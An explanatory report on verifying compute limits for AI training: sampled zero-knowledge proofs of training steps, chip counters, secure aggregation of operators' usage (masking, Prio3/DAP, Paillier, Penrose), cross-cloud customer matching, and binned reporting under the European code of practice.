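The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. A test configuration with 13 billion weights ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte GPU. Committing to the values adds more work. With one hash-based method, a server processor took 463 seconds to commit to about 268 million numbers and prove a statement about them.

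*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training is also harder to prove than inference because it involves far more computation and data and tolerates conversion to simpler number formats less well. Most proof systems depend on that conversion because they prove a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, while the GPUs use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. The results can differ because rounding makes the order of addition matter. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) − 1,000 gives 0, but (1,000 − 1,000) + 4 gives 4.

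Baker and colleagues roughly estimated that a proof takes about 500,000 times as much work as the computation it covers. They compared zkLLM, which took 803 seconds per proof, with ordinary inference at 668 tokens a second. Ordinary inference would produce about 536,000 tokens in 803 seconds, so the estimate apparently treats each proof as producing one new token. A training step, however, uses predictions at every position in the text. Spreading the 803 seconds over all 2,048 tokens gives an overhead factor of about 260, though that leaves out the backward pass. VeriLoRA's factor of a thousand is therefore a better guide to training, even though it comes from fine-tuning.

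### Proving a sample of the run

A developer could prove only randomly chosen training steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that do this for machine-learning services. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a version for the largest models. Their design covers pre-training, the long first phase of training, for dense models, in which every part of the model processes every token. Their cost estimates use Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

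The protocol has six stages:

1. *Commitment.* Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes a private specification of the training step, the dataset and the starting weights. It also declares a maximum number of operations.
2. *First step.* The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
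3. *Recording.* At every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer. The developer publishes them in a chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before.
4. *Network observation.* A device on the cables between servers hashes the data that passes through.
5. *Challenge.* The auditor signs the end of the chain, then reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer must prove.
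6. *Response.* The developer reloads its saved weights and reruns those steps. It proves in a zkVM that the sampled numbers match the published roots, follow from the specification and agree with the network record.

Without the network device, the developer could invent a consistent set of records for a small run that never happened. The order also matters, because a developer that knew the seed in advance could follow the rules only in the steps the auditor would check.

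The developer must be able to reproduce any step the seed selects. One copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider modest for a cluster of this size. Keeping every copy from a run of 100,000 steps would take a thousand times as much. The auditor could avoid this by freezing and challenging the run in short sections, each with its own seed, before the developer deletes the copies.

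The rerun must also match the original bit for bit. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the developer has to force a fixed order, which slows training.

### How many numbers the auditor has to check

Most of the work in a training step is multiplying large matrices. To check one entry of the result, the zkVM recomputes it from a row of one matrix and a column of the other, using the same rounding as the GPU. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' example, this takes 16,384 multiplications and additions, each requiring about 90 equations. The result has 33.5 million entries, so the developer proves only a random sample.

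If a fraction f of the entries is wrong and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of missing every wrong entry is:

(1 − f)ᵏ

If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong (f = 0.01), checking k = ln(10²⁰) ÷ 0.01, or about 4,605, of them misses the deviation with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, the same certainty requires checking about 46,000 entries. A sample of 4,605 has only about a 1 in 7,300 chance of including a single wrong entry, but this matters little for a compute limit, because hiding a large amount of work changes far more than one entry.

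The auditor also samples steps, which gives much less certainty. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a random sample of 1,000 misses them all with a probability of about 4 in 100,000. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the same sample has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

Cost limits the sample size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. A thousand full steps would cost $14 million, or 14 per cent of the $100 million training budget they assume. They suggest a cheaper mix of 10,000 checks on single operations, 600 on parts of the model and ten on full steps, for about $326,000. Checking ten full steps would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects 1 per cent of steps, so this mix relies heavily on the smaller checks.

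### Keeping the total below the declared maximum

The proof for each step carries the running total that enforces the limit:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max

F_step is the number of operations in one step. If a run like Llama's took 100,000 steps, each would have 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. With a declared maximum of 10²⁵ operations, the developer could prove steps only up to number 26,315.

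A developer that wanted to exceed the limit would have to understate its work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the main ways to do so.

| Hidden work | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | The Merkle tree of the weights has the wrong shape, which one check reveals |
| More layers | The published results of the backward pass don't fit the declared model, and more data passes between servers |
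| Twice as much data | Half the steps use data outside the committed dataset, so seven random checks find one with 99 per cent probability |
| More steps | The network device counts more exchanges than the chain has entries |

Because each of these leaves clear traces, they estimate that checking the compute limit alone would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. They keep the larger budget as their default because a formal analysis might find cases that these checks miss.

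### How firm the estimates are

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training would slow by about 2 to 10 per cent in total. Only the slowdown from forcing a fixed order of calculation was measured on a training run. It was 1.6 per cent for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent for sequences of 8,192, on a model with 7 billion weights running on eight H100s. The reference model is almost 60 times larger and runs on thousands of chips. Developers of such models often split single matrix multiplications across the GPUs in a server, which must then exchange data. The available fixed-order settings cut the speed of that exchange by 64 or 89 per cent, and the design would need new communication software to avoid this.

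They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, compared with six to ten years for new verification chips, but that depends on progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, because nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the number formats GPUs use. Their first target is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. GPUs also occasionally corrupt a number without reporting an error, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, and an auditor would have to distinguish these errors from cheating.

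*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) handles rounding differently. The prover shows that each sampled result lies within a known rounding error, so the GPUs don't have to calculate in a fixed order. In tests on five models, the method wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix calculations. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation without breaking the rule. The paper is also a preprint by one researcher, and it covers inference, where customers worry that a provider will do less work than promised. An auditor enforcing a compute limit worries instead that the developer did more work than it declared.

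The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leaves out several common ways of building models:

- *Mixture-of-experts models.* The model decides during the run which experts process each token, so the specification cannot fix the calculation in advance.
- *Reinforcement learning.* The model learns from its own outputs, so the developer would also have to prove how the model generated them.
- *Training across several data centres.* Different parties may control different parts of the network, while the design assumes that the auditor can observe all of it.

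The network device also cannot see traffic between GPUs inside one server, so the auditor has no independent evidence to compare with the developer's records of that traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to extend the design to cover all these cases.

### Combining run proofs with chip totals

A training proof constrains only the declared run, so an auditor can't use it to detect a second run on another cluster where they installed no device. Chip totals include all work on registered chips but don't identify what that work was.

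Counters and training proofs together make compute accounting possible. The counters give the operator's total compute, S, and the proofs give the total for each declared run, Fⱼ. The compute left after subtracting the declared runs from S has to fit within the allowance for unexplained work.

Suppose an operator's chips did 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a quarter, and the operator proves two training runs of 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 0.9 × 10²⁵. That leaves 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained, enough for a hidden run above the European threshold. If the allowance for unexplained operations is 5 × 10²⁴, the operator has to explain another 8 × 10²⁴.

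The operator could prove that the difference is within the allowance without disclosing any of the totals. It would commit to S and to each Fⱼ in the form that allows arithmetic, then apply a range check to the difference. The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues makes each run's total public, so engineers would have to change it first.

The proof would also need to show which chips did the work. Otherwise an operator could train a declared model on unregistered chips and use that run to account for its registered chips' activity. Each chip could include the Merkle root of its latest results in its signed counter record, so that a verifier could check that the results in a training proof came from registered chips during the right period. The training proof and the chip counters would also have to count repeated calculations in the same way.

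Each method would be a check on the other. If an operator reset its counters to show 2 × 10²⁵ operations but had proved a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ on the same chips, the remainder would be negative and the verifier would know that something was wrong. This check would not catch an operator that removed only undeclared work from its counters.

For many companies, inference would make up much of the remainder. Song reports that FlashProve, an earlier system that proves individual answers, takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as the model takes to read the prompt. Proving every answer at that rate would be impractical, but an operator could commit to all its answers and prove a random one in every thousand. That would add about 7 to 9 per cent to the computation for reading prompts. If 1 per cent of a million claimed answers were invented to explain hidden work, the sample would almost certainly include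 some.

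## Adding up usage across operators without revealing each one's share

A proof about one operator's chips does not cover what the same customer ran on another operator's chips. Suppose a developer trains one model on rented chips, using 4 × 10²⁴ operations at each of three cloud companies and moving the partly trained weights from one to the next. Each company can truthfully prove that the customer stayed under the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations on its chips, but training the model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total. A cap on the total usage of a country or an industry has the same problem, because each operator knows only its own part of the total.

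Secure aggregation lets operators add up their usage without sending their figures to a person they all trust. They exchange numbers that look random, and only the total is revealed. Cryptographers have three main ways to do this, which differ mostly in who has to be honest.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose operators A, B and C used 40, 25 and 10 units of compute. Each pair agrees on a random number between 0 and 999 that nobody else knows: 312 for A and B, 845 for A and C, and 530 for B and C. In each pair, the operator that comes first in the alphabet adds the number to its usage and the other subtracts it. Each operator then adds or subtracts 1,000 until its result is between 0 and 999, so C's result of 10 − 845 − 530 = −1,365 becomes 635.

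| Operator | Usage | Masks | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +312 +845 | 197 |
| B | 25 | −312 +530 | 243 |
| C | 10 | −845 −530 | 635 |
| Total | 75 | 0 | 1,075 → 75 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. Someone who sees only the value 197 learns nothing about A's usage, because the right masks could have turned any usage into 197.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, built a full protocol on this idea. They wanted to train models on text that people type on their phones, and the server needed only the sum of the phones' updates. Each participant u with input xᵤ publishes

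yᵤ = xᵤ + Σ sᵤᵥ (for every v after u) − Σ sᵥᵤ (for every v before u)

where sᵤᵥ is the mask that u and v share.

Each pair can derive its masks from one shared secret, which they create by Diffie–Hellman key agreement. In a toy version that keeps only remainders after division by 23, A picks the secret 7 and publishes 13, the remainder of 2⁷. B picks the secret 4 and publishes 16, the remainder of 2⁴. A raises 16 to the 7th power, B raises 13 to the 4th, and both get 18. With numbers of realistic size, an outsider who saw only the published values could not work out the shared secret. A pseudorandom generator then stretches that secret into as many random-looking masks as the pair needs.

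The masks cancel only if everyone reports. If C loses its connection after A and B have sent 197 and 243, the sum is 440, which still contains the masks that A and B shared with C. Bonawitz and colleagues have every participant split its secret key into shares beforehand and give one to each of the others. Any t participants can then rebuild the key. The server collects shares of C's key, recomputes the two masks, 845 and 530, and removes them to get 65, the combined usage of A and B.

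That repair creates a new risk. If C was merely slow and its 635 arrives a minute later, the server can remove the same masks and read C's 10. A dishonest server could do this on purpose by claiming that C had dropped out. So each participant also adds a private mask and splits it into shares as well. If C's private mask is 271, C sends 906 instead of 635. For each participant, the server may ask for shares of either the pairwise key or the private mask, and honest participants never hand over both. If 906 arrives late, the server can remove only the pairwise masks, which leaves 281, the sum of C's 10 and its private mask.

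This machinery suits thousands of phones, some of which always go offline. Three rival operators should not continue the calculation without C, because A and B could each subtract their own usage from the total of 65 and learn exactly what the other used. The three operators could set t to the size of the whole group, so that a missing operator stops the calculation before anyone learns anything. Any operator could then block the result, so an agreement would have to treat blocking it as a refusal to report.

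A few operators with one number each would need little computation and exchange very little data. With 1,024 phones, each holding about a million 16-bit numbers, Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol sent 1.73 times as much data as sending the numbers openly would have. To resist a server that invents participants, the protocol needs a trusted list of everyone's signing keys, which a treaty body or regulator could keep alongside the chip registry.

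### Splitting each number between servers

Operators that would rather not deal with one another can use the secret sharing described earlier, with two servers run by independent organisations holding the shares. If A splits 40 into 713 and 327, B splits 25 into 208 and 817, and C splits 10 into 466 and 544, each server adds up the shares it receives and drops the thousands, which leaves 387 and 688. These add up to 1,075, or 75 without the thousands.

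*Prio* (2017), a paper by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh of Stanford, describes this simple scheme and then deals with participants who cheat. If C entered 960 instead of 10, the total would wrap round to 25, and neither server would detect the false entry, because a share of 960 looks as random as a share of 10. An operator could remove its rivals' usage from the total this way, as well as its own.

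*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies Prio3, a faster descendant of Prio that prevents this. In the version for sums, each participant splits the binary digits of its number between the servers, along with a short proof. The proof does the same job as the range check in a threshold proof. Each server checks its half of the proof, and the servers combine their results without seeing the number. At eight bytes per digit, a usage figure of 24 binary digits would take 192 bytes per server, plus the proof.

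No server can see an individual number as long as at least one of them follows the protocol and keeps its shares private, but the total is correct only if all of them follow the protocol. Barnes and colleagues point out that a server can change the result undetected by altering its own sum. If the first server above reported 357 instead of 387, the published total would fall from 75 to 45.

Adding servers improves privacy, since only one has to be honest, but it also adds parties that could falsify or block the total. Two servers could collude without leaving a trace by exchanging files, even years later if they had kept the shares. Two rival governments would have good reason not to collude, since neither wants the other to see its companies' figures. But the total could be inaccurate, because the home government might lower its companies' total and the foreign one might raise it.

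Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* that if both servers store unencrypted shares with the same cloud vendor, the vendor can recombine them. In compute metering, that vendor could well be one of the operators being measured.

Their protocol, DAP, specifies how participants and servers exchange the messages that Prio3 and similar schemes need. Neither DAP nor Prio3 is a finished standard. The Prio3 specification, backed by the cryptography research group that works alongside the IETF, reached its 22nd draft in August 2026. DAP reached draft 20 on 21 October 2026, and that draft still changed the message format. The IETF listed DAP as waiting for a revision and for another document it depends on. The working group had planned to submit DAP for approval by December 2023.

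Engineers have nevertheless used the method at scale. In 2020 ISRG began building a Prio service to measure how well COVID-19 exposure-notification apps worked, and had it running by the end of the year. It later reported processing more than 12 billion metrics. The project's partners were Apple, Google, the research organisation MITRE and the US National Cancer Institute, and public health authorities received the results (Geoghegan, 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*).

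Firefox uses DAP for some of its usage statistics. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) says the company needed an independent organisation, because splitting data between two of its own servers would not have protected users. According to Divvi Up, ISRG's aggregation service, one server belongs to Divvi Up and the other to Mozilla, which also receives the final result. A Firefox user's privacy therefore depends on ISRG never giving its shares to Mozilla. Rival chip operators would need a similarly independent organisation, and they would have more at stake than browser statistics.

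### Adding encrypted numbers

With additively homomorphic encryption, a server can add numbers that it cannot read. Each operator encrypts its usage with the same public key, the server combines the encrypted values, and the holder of the private key decrypts only the result. In the widely used Paillier scheme, the encryption of a number c is

Enc(c) = gᶜ × rⁿ, keeping the remainder after division by n²

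where n and g are public and r is a fresh random number. Multiplying two encrypted values adds the numbers inside them, because gᵃ × gᵇ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ, while the random parts merge into another random part.

In a toy version with n = 33 and g = 34, the three operators used 8, 5 and 2 blocks of five units. With the random numbers 2, 5 and 7, they send 536, 257 and 607. The server multiplies these and keeps the remainder after division by 33² = 1,089, which is 955. The key holder knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and uses this to calculate the private exponent, 10. It raises 955 to the 10th power and takes the remainder after division by 1,089, which is 595, then subtracts 1 and divides by 33 to get 18. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 33 gives 15 blocks, or 75 units.

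The key holder could also decrypt each operator's value if the server passed it on, so the two must not collude. The operators could remove this risk by splitting the private key among themselves and decrypting the total together. Nobody could then read an individual operator's value unless all the operators agreed to decrypt it.

### Penrose: encrypted counters from GPUs

McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, apply Paillier encryption to performance counters from GPUs. Their aim is to help chip designers, who can study their own test programs but rarely see what customers run. Two of the paper's four authors work at Nvidia. The system runs on unmodified chips in six steps:

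1. *Sampling.* A GPU runs a long sequence of small programs called kernels. Software reads the performance counters for one kernel in every 10,000 and randomly shifts its starting point every ten minutes.
2. *Labelling.* It turns a sequence of 10,000 kernel identifiers into hashes that serve as an anonymous label for the application.
3. *Local summary.* After 10,000 samples, it sorts the readings into a histogram with 128 bins. One histogram might show how often the memory was 10, 20 or 90 per cent busy.
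4. *Encryption.* It encrypts every bin with the chip designer's public key and sends the histogram through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address.
5. *Addition.* An aggregation server multiplies the encrypted bins of histograms with the same or a very similar label.
6. *Decryption.* Once a day, the designer collects the encrypted sums and decrypts them.

McDougall and colleagues assume that the aggregation server and the designer do not collude and that both are "honest-but-curious", meaning they follow the protocol but study everything they receive. If they colluded, the designer could decrypt individual histograms, although Tor would still hide who had sent them.

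They measured the slowdown on an Nvidia A100 GPU with 154 deep-learning programs. Sampling one kernel in 1,000 slowed the programs by 7.55 per cent on average, so they chose to sample one in 10,000, which reduced the average slowdown to 0.045 per cent. Some short programs still slowed by up to 7 per cent.

They then ran the system on 32 A100s for 470 hours of computing. With eight or more programs running at once, it gathered data on nearly all of their kernels within 4 to 12 hours. Histograms built from the samples differed from complete ones by 1.12 per cent on average, and the larger errors fell in bins that accounted for almost none of the running time.

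The results for larger fleets come from a simulation in which 100,000 GPUs, each active a tenth of the time, ran 2,000 different programs. After 8 to 24 hours, the server had data on more than 99 per cent of the programs' kernels. The simulator reproduced the 32-GPU results exactly. In a separate test, 100 machines imitated the network traffic of 100,000 GPUs. These checks make the cost estimates credible, but nobody has run Penrose on 100,000 real GPUs.

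Encryption takes little compute. A client needs 105 to 431 milliseconds to encrypt a histogram, which it does about once every 50 minutes. One ordinary server can add 8,075 histograms a second, and 100,000 GPUs would send about 33 a second. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the server would cost about $6,000 a year, or six cents per GPU. A usage report would need one number instead of 128, so it would take even less compute.

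They rejected differential privacy because, in their experiments, the noise spoiled the fine detail that chip designers need. They rely instead on encryption and Tor, which protect each contribution until the designer decrypts the sum but do not limit what the sum reveals. This may be enough for popular programs that run on thousands of GPUs.

A compute agreement would also strain Penrose's assumptions that people join voluntarily and report honestly. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could send false histograms, but they judge zero-knowledge proofs of valid input too resource-intensive for their purpose. They suggest instead that Nvidia's H100 could sign its counters with its built-in key, which would help only if the verifier could trust the counters.

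Anonymity is another obstacle. Penrose opens a new Tor connection for each histogram so that the server can't link reports from the same user. An operator with 10,000 GPUs could therefore report from only 1,000 of them without the server detecting the omission. A metering system would have to replace these anonymous connections with something like the one-time tags described earlier, which hide a chip's identity but still let the server count chips.

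### What a small group gives away

When the total of 75 appears, A can subtract its own 40 and learn that B and C used 35 together. If A and B share their figures, they learn that C used exactly 10. Perfect cryptography does not prevent this. Bonawitz and colleagues' security theorem guarantees only that colluding participants learn nothing beyond their own inputs and the sum of everyone else's, which here is C's figure alone.

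Phone statistics avoid the problem by mixing many people's data. DAP lets the parties set a minimum batch size, below which the servers refuse to release a result. Geoghegan and colleagues leave the choice of minimum to each application. A minimum would do little for an industry with three large operators. Counting each company's data centres as separate participants could increase the batch from three reports to thirty, but company A would still know which ten were its own.

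Differences between totals can also expose an operator. If the published total is 75 for A, B and C, and 95 the next month after D joins, readers can estimate D's usage at about 20. DAP allows its servers to use each report only once and to release the total for each time slot only once, so nobody can get totals for the same month with and without D, but readers can still compare one month with the next.

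A company may also know some of its rivals' inputs from ordinary business. A cloud provider that rents chips to another operator has a good idea of how much that operator used them. Geoghegan and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this, called a Sybil attack, in which an attacker adds fake participants with known inputs and then subtracts those inputs from the total. They propose authenticating participants, which works well for a short list of named operators but does not detect companies that share data privately.

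The operators could make the published total less precise by giving a range or adding random noise. They could also publish only whether the total exceeds the limit.

| Published result | What A learns about B and C | What A and B together learn about C |
|---|---|---|
| The total, 75 | They used exactly 35 | It used exactly 10 |
| "At most 100" | They used at most 60 | It used at most 35 |
| "At most 80" | They used at most 40 | It used at most 15 |

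The single answer is safest when the limit is far above normal use. Near the limit it reveals almost as much as the total.

Computing that answer also requires comparing the hidden total with the limit. The Prio3 schemes that Barnes and colleagues specify calculate sums but do not check whether a sum is above 100. The two servers, which hold 387 and 688, could make the comparison with a garbled circuit, a standard tool of secure multiparty computation.

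The first server writes the calculation as a network of logic gates that adds the two numbers, drops the thousands and compares the result with 100. For each wire it generates two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts each gate's output labels so that anyone holding one label for each input can decrypt exactly one of them. The second server receives labels for both numbers. It gets those for its own number through oblivious transfer, which hides from the first server which labels it took. It works through the gates without knowing what any label means, and only the last gate's label translates into "yes" or "no".

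The extra computation is small. Adding and comparing 24-digit binary numbers takes on the order of 100 gates that need encryption, at about 32 bytes each with a common method, so the circuit would be roughly 3 kilobytes. Totals counted in single operations have 84 digits and would need three or four times as much. The other drawbacks are harder to reduce. The servers have to be online together, engineers have to audit more complicated code, and a dishonest first server could build a circuit that always outputs "yes". Protocols that catch such a server need several times more data, but that is still very little for one comparison a month.

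More simply, the operators could let one party learn the total. For instance, the holder of a Paillier key could decrypt the total, 75, and publish a zero-knowledge proof that it is at most 100. The public would learn only one bit, but the key holder could do all the subtraction described above.

### Matching one customer across several clouds

In the opening example, the limit applied to one customer who used three clouds, so the companies need a separate total for each customer, but they won't want to exchange customer lists. Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest to each other.

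One version uses the same arithmetic as Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each cloud turns a customer's registered name into a number with a hash function and raises it to a secret power. The clouds then swap lists, and each raises the other's values to its own secret power. The order in which the two powers are applied does not matter, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same value on both. In the toy version with remainders after division by 23, suppose a customer's name hashes to 3 and the clouds' secrets are 4 and 7. The first cloud turns 3 into 12, and the second turns 12 into 16. If the second cloud goes first, it turns 3 into 2, and the first turns 2 into 16. A different customer, whose name hashes to 4, has a final value of 2.

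The secret powers are needed because an attacker could reverse a plain hash of a company's name by guessing. So few companies rent large numbers of AI chips that a laptop could hash all their names in seconds. The hashes in Penrose's application labels are much harder to reverse because there are about 10³² possible sequences of eight kernels. McDougall and colleagues calculate that reversing them would take an attacker with the whole Bitcoin network's computing power about 3,100 years.

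In 2019, Google released Private Join and Compute, software that combines this matching with homomorphic encryption. It tells two parties how many entries their lists share and the sum of the values attached to those entries. For example, an advertiser could learn the total amount spent by people who saw an advertisement. Enforcing a compute limit requires a separate sum for each customer, so engineers would have to change the last step.

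Matching the clouds two at a time would also fail in the opening example. Each pair would find 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold, and no pair would find the full 1.2 × 10²⁵. All the clouds have to take part at once:

1. Each cloud lists its customers' hashed names, with each customer's usage encrypted under a key that the clouds hold jointly.
2. Every list passes through every cloud. Each cloud raises all the names to its secret power, refreshes the encryption so that nobody can recognise an entry, and shuffles the list.
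3. A server groups entries with the same final value and multiplies their encrypted usages, as Penrose's server does with histograms.
4. The clouds jointly compare each hidden total with the limit and reveal only which entries exceed it.

If an entry is over the limit, the clouds can work together to identify the customer. The server would still see how many customers each cloud has and how many use several clouds, unless the clouds padded their lists with fake customers who have zero usage.

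The method finds a customer only if every cloud records it under the same identity. A developer that rents through three subsidiaries will appear as three small customers. The clouds would need a common identifier for the company that ultimately controls each account, and a reliable way to verify it. A cloud could also add a rival's best-known customers to its own list, with zero usage, to see which ones matched. The protocol above makes this harder by hiding individual matches from the clouds, but they would still need evidence that each listed customer was real.

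### Tying each input to signed records

So far nothing stops B from entering 5 instead of 25. The masks would still cancel, the range check would pass, and the total would come out as 55. Geoghegan and colleagues note that their scheme can verify that a measurement is valid but not that it is true. One person lying about a website visit barely changes a statistic over millions of people, but one operator's lie would noticeably change the total for a group of three. Operators also have a strong reason to understate their usage.

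The commitments that allow arithmetic, from earlier sections, close most of this gap. Before the aggregation, B publishes a commitment to its usage, g²⁵ × hʳ. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden number is the sum of signed readings from all its registered chips. A and C do the same. Anyone can multiply the three commitments to get a commitment to the true total:

g⁴⁰⁺²⁵⁺¹⁰ × hᴿ = g⁷⁵ × hᴿ

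R is the sum of the three operators' random numbers. The operators run the secure aggregation once on their usage and again on their random numbers, then publish the two totals, 75 and R. The verifier checks that these match the combined commitment. If B had entered 5, the published usage total would be 55, which would not match. The same check would catch a server that changed its column total, so a pair of rival governments becomes a more realistic choice to run the servers.

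A failed check does not show who cheated. The operators can fix this by also committing to each share they send. A server can then test each share when it arrives and reject any operator whose share does not match its commitment. The operators can test the servers' column totals in the same way. If the operators want to reveal only whether they kept the limit, they can skip publishing the total of 75 and prove that the number inside the combined commitment is at most 100. They would have to compute that proof jointly, because none of them knows the total.

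Chips could also report directly to the servers, without the operator adding up their readings first. Geoghegan and colleagues say authentication is practical for devices that manufacturers program with an identity. Each chip would split its signed reading between the servers. The operator would still control the network, so the servers would need to count reports against the registry and treat a missing report like a missing reading in a fleet proof.

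### Where organisations have pooled secrets before

Boston's wage-gap study is probably the best-known case of competitors using secure computation. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure pay differences by sex and race, but employers would not hand over their payrolls. Researchers at Boston University built a web tool that split each employer's figures so that neither the university nor the council could read them alone. In the 2017 round, 114 employers with about 167,000 employees contributed. The output was a set of sums across companies, which is close to what a compute total requires. But the employers were volunteers and no one checked their figures against payroll records, so an employer could have understated its pay gap and slightly distorted the average without breaking any agreement.

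MIT's SCRAM project worked with a much smaller group, six large companies that wanted to learn which security failures cost the most money without disclosing their own losses. They encrypted answers about 171 security measures and the losses from 49 incidents, and the system released only combined results. Six is about the number of large operators that a compute agreement might cover in one country. SCRAM had the same subtraction problem, since any company could subtract its own losses from a published sum and learn the other five's combined losses.

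An Estonian study is closer to customer matching. In 2015, statisticians there linked tax and education records to study whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time. Because the law kept the two sets of records apart, the agencies split each record among three servers, which matched and analysed about ten million tax records and half a million education records without reconstructing any of them. This is far more data than a list of cloud customers, so the amount of data is unlikely to prevent matching across clouds. Estonia did have an advantage that the clouds lack, because its citizens have a national identity number that appears in both databases, and they can't easily acquire another.

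## Reporting in coarse bins or with added noise

An operator can protect its usage figure without cryptography by publishing a range, or bin, that contains it. If it did 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a quarter, it could report "10²⁵ to 10²⁶". The choice of bins determines how much the report reveals and whether it can show that the operator kept to a limit.

### What the width of a bin gives away

Suppose the verifier already knows that the operator did between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

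| Reporting rule | Report for 3.7 × 10²⁵ | Possible reports | Most a report can reveal on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below 10²⁵ | Above | 2 | 1 bit |
| Powers of ten | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Each bin spans a doubling, starting at 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Two significant figures | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 270 | 8.1 bits |

The limit has to be the edge of a bin, or some reports won't show whether the operator stayed under it. With the doubling bins, an operator that did 9 × 10²⁴ operations would report "8 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵", a range that extends past the limit of 10²⁵. Bins with edges at powers of ten avoid this problem, and fewer of them are needed.

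A rival can use other information to narrow a bin. If it estimates from power data that usage is between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3.5 × 10²⁵, it can combine that estimate with the doubling bin in the table to narrow the range to between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 3.5 × 10²⁵.

A move between bins can reveal even more. Suppose an operator reports monthly in powers of ten, and one month it moves from the bin just below 10²⁵ operations to the one just above. A rival that knows the operator's usage never grows by more than 10 per cent a month can conclude that it did at least about 9.1 × 10²⁴ operations in the first month and no more than 1.1 × 10²⁵ in the second. The rival then knows both figures to within about 10 per cent, even though each bin's upper limit is ten times its lower limit.

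With running totals, the date when a total enters a new bin reveals the rate of work. An operator that works at a steady pace and crosses 10²⁵ operations during its fifth week must be doing between 2 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations a week. Longer reporting periods make such dates less precise. The bin edges also have to stay fixed, because two reports about the same quarter with different bins would narrow the range of possible figures, just as repeated threshold questions do.

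### Proving that the figure is in its bin

The operator can prove its bin with two range checks on the hidden total, S. For a bin from L to U, the checks are S − L ≥ 0 and U − S ≥ 0. The four chips in the earlier example were busy for a total of 90 hours. To prove that this total is in the bin "51 to 100 hours", the operator shows that 90 − 51 = 39 and 100 − 90 = 10 each fit into seven binary digits, without revealing either number.

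If the operator claimed "0 to 50 hours", the second difference would be −40 and the range check would fail. The bins don't overlap, so the operator can prove a claim for only one of them. The extra check adds fewer than a hundred equations, even for totals counted in single operations.

### Rounding in the European code of practice

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to documenting each model, and the code includes a form for this. The form sets one level of precision for the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, and usually a lower one for national authorities.

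| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Order of magnitude, such as 10²⁴ |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip, to one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months or over 6 months |
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges, from "1–500M" to ">1T" |
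| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

Developers submit items from the form only when the AI Office requests them, for itself or on behalf of a national authority. The Office may request only items that are strictly necessary, and both recipients must keep the answers confidential.

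The energy figure could undo the rounding of the compute figure. If the chips did 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, including the energy for cooling, an authority that saw 1.0 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours could estimate the run at 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is much more precise than "10²⁵". Anyone who designs bins has to check all the published figures together.

The form also gives no rule for finding the order of magnitude. If a developer drops the leading digits, "10²⁵" means anything from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and the AI Act's threshold is the lower edge of that range. If it rounds to the nearest power of ten, "10²⁵" means roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the authority can't tell whether the model is above or below the threshold.

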